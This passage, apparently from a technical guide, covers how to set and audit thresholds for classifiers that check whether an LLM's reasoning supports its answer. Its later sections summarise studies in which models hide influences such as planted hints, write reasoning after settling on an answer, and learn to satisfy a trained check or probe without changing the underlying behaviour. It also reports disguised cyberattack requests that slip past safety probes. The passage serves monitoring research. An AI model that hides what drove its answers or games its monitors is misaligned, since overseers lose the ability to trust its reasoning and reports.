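Reasoning raised accuracy in every row and lowered recall at a 1% false alarm rate. At its default threshold of 0.5, the Llama model with reasoning found 76.9% of unsafe text but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 1% removed most of the correct detections too.

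Chegini and colleagues trace this to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each word and recorded the score. In one example, a user asked for a one-minute video script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave the request a 9% probability of being unsafe, then wrote about scams and get-rich-quick schemes until the probability reached 99%. With reasoning, most scores ended up near 0 or 1, and the mistakes were as extreme as the correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them well.

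One exception to the pattern was CovidQA, a set of medical questions, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, because its reasoning led to few false alarms there. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well almost everywhere. For QwQ-32B on unsupported answers, average recall at 1% false alarms was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without and 58.0% when the two scores were averaged.

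Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worst. On unsafe text, recall at 1% false alarms was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and on several datasets recall was zero. Many examples share the same few stated scores, as with the judge in Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, so there may be no threshold that gives a false alarm rate near 1%.

A small consistency classifier doesn't have this problem because it writes no reasoning. The results matter more for an operator who sends doubtful answers to an LLM judge or trains the classifier on a judge's scores. In both cases, it would be worth comparing the judge's label probabilities with and without reasoning, at the false alarm rate that is acceptable for the service.

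### How much data a threshold needs

An operator can audit the pass threshold by having people check a random sample of answers that passed. Suppose that they check 300 and find no mismatch. If the true rate of mismatches among passes is u, the chance of this happening is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, and warn that a treatment may be harmful even if nobody in a small trial was harmed. A quick approximation is 3/n, the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

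Finding no mismatches in 149 passes is enough to show that the mismatch rate is below 2%. Finding just one in 300 raises the upper bound considerably, to about 1.6%. In the 10,000-answer example, where the true rate is 1.2%, an audit of 300 passes would find three or four mismatches on average.

The audit has to be a random sample of the passes, and the answers have to be independent, so thirty versions of each of ten questions don't count as 300 answers. Even if the average is below 2%, the threshold may be in the wrong place, because the answers just above it will be worse than the average pass. The operator would have to audit those separately.

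Measuring the miss rate takes more labels, because only inconsistent answers count toward it. If a random sample of 1,000 answers contains 50 inconsistent ones and 10 of those pass, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 33%.

There is a minimum for false alarms as well. Suppose that a developer has m consistent answers and puts the threshold at the lowest score among them. If that threshold would flag more than a share α of all consistent answers, the chance that none of the m fell below it is less than (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so

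m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

Gao calculates that a 5% budget needs at least 59 independent consistent answers and a 1% budget needs 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23 usable examples, too few even for a 10% budget, so the system set no threshold.

With exactly 59 answers, the lowest score sets the threshold, so if one consistent answer happens to score very badly, the classifier may catch almost nothing. A developer needs 93 answers to use the second-lowest score instead. More data makes the false alarm rate more certain, but it can't help a classifier that gives consistent and inconsistent answers the same scores.

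### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold so that an average error rate on new data stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it to work with any model, however badly calibrated. To limit false alarms, the developer collects n consistent answers and counts how many score below each possible threshold t. If that count is k(t), the method chooses the highest t for which

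(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next answer as a false alarm, which is the worst case. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the count can be at most 4, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new consistent answer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%.

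The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high. With 100 answers, about 44% of sets would give an actual false alarm rate above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with a stricter kind of rule that keeps the rate below the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Gao's rule is also of this kind. The table shows the difference for 100 consistent answers and a 5% budget.

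| Rule | Answers allowed below the threshold | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 5 | Nothing for new answers, which average 5.9% false alarms |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | At most 5% on average over calibration sets |
| Gao's rule | 1 | At most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets |

Conformal risk control needs 19 consistent answers for a 5% budget, compared with 59 for the stricter rule. The stricter rule makes more sense if the operator will set the threshold once and use it for months, since a bad threshold from an unlucky calibration set would stay in use all that time.

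Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on step-by-step maths solutions. A separate model scored each step, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score below the threshold. Both rules kept false alarms within their limits, and conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions because it is less conservative. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. When the researchers replaced the separate model's scores with the answering model's own token probabilities, detection at a false alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. The guarantee on false alarms still held with the worse scores, so it doesn't show that a classifier detects errors well.

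The first of the method's two main assumptions is that moving the threshold in one direction can only lower the error rate. This is true of false alarms and the miss rate, but not of the share of passes that are inconsistent, which may be the number an operator cares about most. Suppose 100 answers pass and 2 of them are inconsistent. If a higher threshold removes 20 answers, all consistent, the share rises from 2% to 2.5%.

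Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases and proves a weaker guarantee. If the developer picks the lowest threshold at which the share of errors among accepted answers is at most α, the expected share on new data is at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking when one answer leaves the data, and E[K] is its average. With α = 0.02, n = 999 and an average K of 5, the limit is about 3% instead of 2%. Ashok and May's rule for their probes has the same form but no correction of this kind. When the probes predicted whether a model would follow a required format, accuracy among the accepted predictions fell as low as 84% on one dataset, against a target of 90%.

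An operator can avoid the problem by instead limiting the share of all answers that are both inconsistent and passed. Raising the pass threshold can only lower this share, so the original method applies. In the 10,000-answer example at a 5% base rate, this share is 1%.

Setting both thresholds at once causes a similar difficulty, because the original method searches along a single scale. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the one threshold in its check for false statements. Its check for omissions has two settings, so it instead tests candidate pairs in a fixed order.

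The second assumption is that the calibration answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Answers from edited transcripts are not exchangeable with real ones, and updating the answering model or changing the mix of questions can also break the assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that violate it, but an operator who can't tell how the new answers differ will still need new labels.

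## Checking thresholds on new tasks and new models

A threshold chosen on one set of data can stop working when users ask different questions or the answering model changes. The classifier may get worse at ranking answers, or it may rank them as well as before but give them all higher or lower scores. Even if the classifier behaves exactly as before, mismatches between reasoning and answer may become more common, so a larger share of the answers that pass will be mismatched.

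The table shows invented results for one classifier with a fixed pass threshold. An answer counts as flagged if it gets a warning or fails.

| Situation | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Answers flagged | Passes that are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 5% base rate | 0.96 | 5% | 20% | 9% | 1.1% |
| Ranking gets worse | 0.81 | 5% | 65% | 6% | 3.5% |
| All scores shift upwards | 0.96 | 1% | 44% | 4% | 2.3% |
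| Base rate rises to 20% | 0.96 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5.0% |

A fall in AUROC means the ranking is worse, and moving the threshold won't fix that. In the second row, lowering the miss rate back to 20% would require flagging about 35% of the consistent answers. The developer has to retrain the classifier on labelled examples from the new setting or give it better input. In the third row, only the threshold is wrong, and raising it until false alarms return to 5% also brings the miss rate back to 20%. In the last row, the error rates haven't changed, so the developer only needs to correct the scores for the new base rate.

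An operator who only counts alarms could easily misread these cases. When the scores shift upwards, the miss rate more than doubles, but the share of flagged answers falls from 9% to 4%, which looks like an improvement. When the ranking gets worse, the false alarm rate stays at 5%, so a check on consistent answers alone would not detect the problem.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that check whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They fitted a simple activation probe in each of 20 subject areas, then applied each probe and its threshold to the other 19. AUROC averaged 0.952 in the original area and 0.943 elsewhere, so the probes ranked texts almost as well in new areas. The thresholds transferred much less well. A threshold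 set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in other areas, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile.

Resetting a threshold can take very few labels. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.908 on the same data but an F1 of 0.158 at its built-in threshold. With a threshold set using ten labelled pairs, its F1 was 0.804.

A stable AUROC doesn't show that a classifier is checking what it is meant to check. Sadhu and colleagues' probe was just as accurate when they deleted the rule or replaced it with a different one, so it was probably detecting descriptions of wrongdoing in general. A consistency classifier that ignores the reasoning could also keep a stable AUROC on new tasks.

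Better ranking doesn't guarantee a better threshold either. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) scores biomedical terms that a panel has proposed for a database. On datasets left out of training, its method raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.856. But with thresholds meant to make 95% of the accepted terms correct, only 89.8% were correct, barely more than the 89.3% with the simpler method. According to the paper, a small set of labels from the new data doesn't always fix this.

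In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five activation probes ranked examples less accurately on matched pairs than on data like their training data. Their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on the familiar data and 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33.

A large safety margin can help a threshold hold on new data. *CARE*, the system for checking medical summaries, set its omission thresholds so cautiously that they stayed within their 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers to another dataset, and *CARE* reports 15.5% for the exception. The transferred thresholds are less efficient because they no longer suit the data, and the paper still recommends recalibrating them.

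### Did an opinion or a hint change the answer?

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for testing methods that analyse chains of thought. In two of them, the goal is to determine whether something in the prompt changed the model's answer. These two tasks are about faithfulness, but they are also a useful test of thresholds, because the researchers fixed each threshold on familiar data and then used it on a new domain.

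The opinion task uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model, Qwen3-32B, judges each post with and without a sentence such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." In the hint task, the prompt includes a claim that a Stanford professor thinks a particular answer, such as B, is correct.

**Labelling by repeated sampling.** A single pair of responses can't show that the opinion mattered, because the model may give different answers to the same prompt. Ivanova and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses with the opinion and 50 without it. The switch rate is how much the share of responses that agree with the opinion rises when the opinion is included. If 10% of responses call the author wrong without the opinion and 60% do with it, the switch rate is 50 points.

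For the opinion task, a response counted as influenced if it gave the suggested answer, the switch rate for its post was above 30 points, and fewer than 15% of responses gave that answer without the opinion. A response counted as uninfluenced if it gave the model's usual answer and the switch rate for its post was below 5 points. The researchers left out the cases in between and kept all responses to a post in the same data split.

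These labels are better than labels from single responses, but they describe the post more than the individual response. In the example above, about one in six of the responses labelled "influenced" would probably have given the same answer without the opinion.

**The methods.** Four of the eight methods learned from labelled responses:

- a linear probe
- an attention probe
- a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once
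- logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights.

The other four used GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge. It received either no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and returned either a label or a score from 0 to 100.

For each probe, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They kept whichever did best on validation data and changed nothing afterwards.

The score is the share of influenced responses that a method flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it clears. Flagging responses by coin flip gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Flagging everything gives 1 × 0, or zero, so a badly placed threshold can make a method score below chance.

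On these two tasks, Ivanova and colleagues adjust the detection rate because some of the answers would have been the same without the nudge. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of adjustment. If a share h of responses give the suggested answer with the nudge and a share c give it without, then

R = (h − c) / h

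adjusted detection rate = min(1, detection rate / R)

With h = 0.8 and c = 0.5, R is 0.375, so a method needs to flag only 37.5% of the suggested answers to get full marks for detection. A coin flip would do that, and its overall score would be 0.5. If Ivanova and colleagues used the formula in this form, 0.25 is too low a baseline for these tasks, especially the hint task, which has no stated limit on c. This could explain why they found higher scores but much lower AUROCs on the hint task than on the opinion task.

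On the opinion task, the linear probe scored 0.81 on new Reddit posts, and the few-shot judge that returned labels scored 0.83. Scores fell sharply in the new domain, sarcasm, where the user gave an opinion on whether a comment was sarcastic. The probes and judges fell to about chance, while the word-frequency classifier lost the least. AUROC fell less than the scores did, so Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of the drop to thresholds that didn't transfer.

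That is probably right for the probes, but it can't explain why the judges' performance also fell, because a judge that returns only a label has no threshold for the researchers to tune.

Another problem is that the methods may have been detecting the model's uncertainty. The researchers interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning, made it answer, and measured how evenly its probability was spread over the options. This measure alone had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. A model is plausibly easier to sway when it is unsure, but a classifier that relied on uncertainty would also flag hard questions on which nobody had offered an opinion.

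For the hint task, the new domain was PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks such as removing marker from wood. The zero-shot judge fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and the word-frequency classifier from 0.65 to 0.40. The attention probe rose from about 0.6 to 0.67, the best result on the new questions. The rise may not mean much, since the 1,196 new responses came from only 20 questions. It's also hard to tell how different the two domains were, because the authors describe the familiar questions both as moral dilemmas and as exam questions in subjects such as science and medicine.

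The hint always pointed to the correct answer. In an earlier version, it could point to a wrong one, and judges reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. When every hint is correct, a model can get the right answer either by following the hint or by working it out, so judges can't tell which it did from correctness alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin's test didn't have this safeguard.

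### Long inputs and other changes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers a larger set of changes. Google's researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and chose the thresholds using only short prompts. In doing so, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports these error rates:

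| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
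| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack, because averaging over so many tokens dilutes a short request. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long input has many more tokens that could score highly by chance, and this probe flagged 82.1% of the harmless ones. (A version with fewer parts flagged 7.8%.)

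Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much. Averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average was cheaper, and it cut misses on long attacks to 3.0% with training on short inputs only. Neither method solved the other problems. The probe with ten-token windows still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story, and the judge missed 20.7% of them.

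These error rates were measured at one fixed threshold for each probe, so they don't show how much of the increase in errors a new threshold would reverse. A developer who sees a similar rise in misses should measure AUROC on long inputs before deciding what to fix.

One way to check a consistency classifier's threshold on new tasks is to measure its errors separately for short and long reasoning. Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, and a classifier trained mainly on easy ones may have had no examples of a mismatch in reasoning thousands of words long.

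### After the answering model changes

An activation probe can perform worse after the model is updated, even if the questions stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four safety-related properties on two small models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The updates were either quantization, which stores the model with less precise numbers to save memory, or fine-tuning, which trains it further. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning cases, depending on the method, but in only 1% to 3% of the quantization cases.

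Drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, compared with 8% for probes that predicted refusals. Small drops in AUROC could also hide larger losses at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 points. Duan's probes mostly read the prompt. In a small extra test, probes that read the response lost more (0.082 compared with 0.030), which suggests that consistency probes may also lose more, because they have to read the response.

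Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered about 98% of the lost performance in the median case, so the new activations usually still contained the information. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. For the probes of personal information and harmful requests, the AUROC returned to about its original level.

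The mapping was tested only between versions of the same model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between different models, even ones with different numbers of activations. They described each example by how similar its activations were to those of several hundred reference examples. Any model can process the same reference examples, so a probe trained on these similarities can run on another model without new labels.

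On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. At 85%, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.84. Results varied widely by task. For predicting the correct answers to general-knowledge questions, AUROC went from 0.962 to 0.959, but on questions about common misconceptions it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, even though probes trained on the new models worked well there. An operator therefore still needs labels from the new model to check whether a transfer worked and to set the threshold.

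A classifier that reads text also needs checking, even though it doesn't depend on the model's activations. An updated model may write shorter reasoning or stop stating its answer at the end, and either change could affect the scores.

### A maintenance routine

People should regularly check a separate random sample of answers for each verdict (pass, warning and fail), labeling each answer without seeing its verdict. The software has to keep the failed answers for this, even if users never saw them.

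Audits need to include answers that passed, even though most of them are fine, because all the misses are among them. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 400 inconsistent answers drew a warning or failed and 100 passed, so the miss rate was 20%. If 1,000 inconsistent answers had passed instead, the miss rate would have been 71%, but an audit of only the warnings and failures would have looked the same.

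Suppose reviewers check 300 answers from each group.

| Verdict | Answers | Inconsistent in the sample | Estimated total inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,175 | 4 of 300 | 109 |
| Warn | 1,340 | 45 of 300 | 201 |
| Fail | 485 | 124 of 300 | 200 |

The estimated miss rate is 109 out of 510, or 21%. Adding up the samples directly would give 4 out of 173, or 2%, because the audit covers a much smaller fraction of the passes. The estimate therefore has to weight each group by its real size.

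The estimate is still rough. Wilson's formula puts the share of passes that are inconsistent between 0.5% and 3.4%, which means about 40 to 280 misses and a miss rate of roughly 10% to 41%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passes, so extra time should go to reviewing more of them.

**Tracking scores.** The operator can compare each week's scores with those from the calibration data without labelling any new answers. A good start is to compare the share of answers in each verdict, the median score, and the lowest and highest tenths of scores. Comparing each kind of question separately helps, because a rise in one can cancel out a fall in another. For example, in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe threshold meant to fire on 10% of text fired on 3.8% of number-heavy answers and 12.7% of chat instructions.

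A change in the scores is a reason to collect labels, because the change alone doesn't show its cause. More low scores could mean that mismatches have become more common or that the classifier now scores good answers lower. To tell these apart, the developer can compare the false alarm rate on newly labelled consistent answers with the intended rate, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does for detectors of attempts to get around a model's safety training. With 300 consistent answers and a 5% target, the classifier should flag about 15, and anything from 8 to 22 could easily be chance. The developer also needs inconsistent answers to check AUROC and the miss rate.

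After fine-tuning or replacing the answering model, the developer should recheck the classifier before reusing the old thresholds. If AUROC has not fallen, the developer can recalibrate the scores and choose new thresholds. If it has, the developer needs to retrain the classifier first, then calibrate the new version and set its thresholds.

Retraining a classifier for a new setting can build on the data it was first trained on. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial conversations to detect situations where a model's output could cause serious harm. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly. Keeping the artificial data also helped, even with 256 new examples. Half of their data were positive examples, so an operator whose mismatches are rare would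 have to label many more answers to find as many mismatches.

A low base rate would also undermine how McKenzie and colleagues chose cases for a second check. They distrusted the calibration of their scores, so they sent the cases closest to the median score to a larger model. That works when about half the cases are positive. If only 5% of answers are inconsistent, nearly all the answers around the median are consistent, and the second check would be wasted on them.

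Audit labels are useful for retraining, but the developer should reserve some questions, with all their responses, for testing only. The test set becomes less reliable when the developer keeps using its results to choose between versions, so it needs fresh questions from time to time. After a model update, it also needs fresh responses, because the old ones show only how well the classifier handles a model no longer in use.

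## What a pass does not show

If a consistency classifier is well calibrated, its thresholds suit the harm each kind of error causes, and regular audits confirm its error rates, then a pass shows that the stated reasoning, read as text, probably supports the answer. It doesn't establish that the answer is right or that the model reached it in the way it describes, though people who see the pass may infer either. False reassurance, which is trust that a pass creates but the evidence behind it doesn't justify, can be common even when the classifier makes few mistakes.

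### Reasoning that comes after the answer

A model can settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the model's output layer to turn its activations into word probabilities, a method known as the logit lens. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

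Five detectors then sorted the mismatches. Of 168,302 detections, 58.0% were steps where the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" and interpret them as text the model wrote after settling on its answer. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model gave the answer to a planning question a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps leading to it. Those steps were logically valid, so a consistency classifier should pass the response.

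The 58% figure is not fully reliable because the detectors overlap and can count one step more than once. It also includes all 5,880 detections from Gemma 3 27B, which fell into this category because of a quirk in how that model limits its output scores. Excluding that model lowers the share only to 56.5%. The method also tracks the correct answer instead of the one the model gave, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong answer.

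A more serious problem is that a probability can be flat and low. If the text has mentioned the right answer but that answer's probability stays near zero, the step counts as confabulated even though the model hasn't committed to anything. This could be common, because about 85% of these detections came from responses in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text stated it. Li and colleagues checked 1,704 of the steps and found an average probability of 0.85 and no change in the model's top answer, but those steps were under 2% of the total.

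Li and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. In these, they cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. The comparison with nearby steps is fairer because they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable. The effect was largest on planning and logic puzzles and absent on competition maths and graduate-level science, which fits what Boppana and colleagues found on easy and hard questions.

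In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from an unrelated response. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. So models do write some reasoning that has little effect on the answer, even if 58% is a poor estimate of how much. (In a pilot with eight questions and a very small model, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, found no measurable dependence on the written reasoning for four of the answers.)

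Reasoning can be sound even if the answer came first, just as a proof can be valid even if the mathematician guessed the result before finding it. A reader can follow the calculation to check that the train arrives at 15:45, regardless of when the model selected B. A pass is misleading when something outside the stated reasoning produced the answer, such as the colleague's note or the applicant's religion.

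Models often leave out influences on their answers. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints in over 9,000 test cases across 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but they admitted noticing them when asked. These admissions are weak evidence, because models that had to report hints also reported some that didn't exist. Young found that models acknowledged hints far more often in a similar experiment, so the rate must depend heavily on the set-up. Mehta's models followed hints about the user's preferences most often and reported them least, which is worrying because ordinary users state their preferences all the time.

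In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, 100 of the 8,175 passes (1.2%) were inconsistent. Now suppose that for 1,000 of the 9,500 consistent answers, the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it had reached in some other way. At the 85% pass rate for consistent answers, 850 of these pass. Adding the 100 inconsistent passes, the stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer in 950 of the 8,175 passes (11.6%).

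Even a perfect classifier, which would pass all 9,500 consistent answers and nothing else, would still have reasoning of this kind in 10.5% of its passes. Reviewers who audited 300 passes would see about 31 of these answers and correctly label them all consistent. Only rerunning the questions without the suspected influence could reveal them.

### Detecting a fault and predicting a wrong answer

The score can also be a very poor estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows this with activation probes that detected planted errors almost perfectly.

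They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and from these made 1,400 worked solutions. In 900 of them, one step had a wrong result and the later steps carried on from it. There were five kinds of error:

- a result that was too high by one
- the wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- the wrong unit
- a result ten times too large
- a percentage taken from the wrong side, such as 70% instead of 30%.

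Goel and colleagues presented the steps to the models as the models' own earlier work, and the models had to continue from them. For each of five model variants, they trained a linear probe to distinguish corrupted solutions from clean ones, then tested whether the same probe could predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

| Model | AUROC for detecting the error | AUROC for predicting a wrong answer |
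|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probes detected errors well but were no better than guessing at predicting wrong answers. Their detection AUROC changed by at most 0.003 when all versions of a problem stayed in the same data split, and it was at least 0.916 on kinds of error they hadn't been trained on.

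Goel and colleagues compared three thresholds: the one given by Youden's rule, 70% of that value, and the 99th percentile of scores on clean solutions. None could separate harmful errors from harmless ones, because the scores didn't rank one kind above the other.

The gap probably arose because every solution in the second test contained an error and the probe was trained only to detect errors, so it would tend to give all of them high scores. A probe trained on wrong final answers might do better. Without thinking enabled, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so few of the planted errors can have turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the figures in the last column are probably imprecise.

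A consistency classifier learns from labels for whether the reasoning supports the answer, so its scores don't necessarily indicate which mismatches matter.

Acting on a correct detection can also do harm. Goel and colleagues tried three responses on 65 corrupted solutions with Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model to recheck its work changed nothing. Regenerating the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to contain an error corrected four wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. An operator whose software automatically retries failed answers should count how many right answers become wrong after a retry.

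### Right answers and valid reasoning

Answers that pass may be only slightly more likely to be right than answers in general. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong and that the reasoning supports 870 of those, roughly the lowest share that Ovalle and colleagues found in English. At the usual rates, 740 of the 870 pass, and so do 26 of the other 130. The 8,175 passes then include 766 wrong answers, or 9.4%, compared with 10% among all answers.

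A model's stated reasoning can also be invalid even when its answer is correct and follows from that reasoning. This is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody can check every step automatically. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, a set of computer-generated school maths problems. The software that generates each problem also records which quantities every step should use, so a program can check the model's solution line by line.

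A small model with 124 million parameters was trained only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested on harder problems, with 4,096 at each level.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of these with invalid reasoning | Share of the invalid reasoning that looks fine without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% | 51% |

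The last column counts solutions that were well formed and had correct arithmetic but used a quantity the problem didn't call for. In one problem, the number of organs in each manatee is its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine). Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A solution that adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee makes no sense but gets the right total, and a consistency classifier should still pass it.

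The checker doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so it can count a solution as valid even when the solution adds two numbers it should multiply and ends in a wrong answer. The true share of invalid reasoning may therefore be higher than the measured share.

Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying the figures to frontier models, which are far larger and learn from very different data. They also didn't test whether the reasoning was faithful. The warning about difficulty probably does carry over. On problems like the training ones, almost every right answer came with valid reasoning, but far fewer did on harder problems, and a developer who looked only at familiar questions would have missed the drop.

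Researchers also trained models on deliberately broken solutions. One model was trained on solutions to other problems, and its own reasoning never passed the check. It still answered 82% of problems correctly at familiar difficulty, though a model trained to write no reasoning reached 88%. A consistency classifier should fail nearly everything the first model writes, even though most of the answers would be correct.

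A pass does not show that the answer is correct, so an operator who cares about correctness has to check it separately, for example by recalculating the result or looking up the claim in a source.

### Training a model to pass

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent, and a pass may then mean less. One way to do this is ACRE, the option-shuffling method from *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The table gives percentages for a seven-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, after standard reinforcement learning, and after ACRE.

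| Measure | Before | Standard | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches the answer, maths questions (MathVista) | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning matches the answer, video questions (MMVU) | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

On MMVU, the model trained with ACRE scored 24.8 points higher than with standard training on the shuffling measure, which ACRE trains on directly, but only 3.1 points higher when GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reasoning matched the answer. That second score was hardly above where the model had started. The model seems to have improved mainly at the test it trained on.

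The model could also have earned the bonus for matching answers without using its reasoning. When it answers again after the shuffle, it still has the question and the picture or video, so it could ignore the reasoning and start over. The size of the bonuses also favours correctness over consistency. A model earns 1 for two matching right answers, 0.9 for two different answers if one is right, and 0.3 for two matching wrong answers.

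The paper concludes that its method produces models that "reason more faithfully", but it doesn't test this with planted hints or edited reasoning. Shuffling the answer options doesn't change the reasoning, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on maths compared with standard training, and it reversed the fall in consistency that standard training had caused. But as with PEX, the score used in training is no longer an independent check, so the developer needs a different test, with labels that played no part in the training. Activation probes carry the same risk, because a model trained against a probe can learn to satisfy it without changing the behaviour the developer wanted to detect.

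### How people respond to reasoning and labels

The harm from a misleading pass depends on whether people rely on it. The closest experiments tested how people react to a model's stated reasoning rather than to a classifier's pass.

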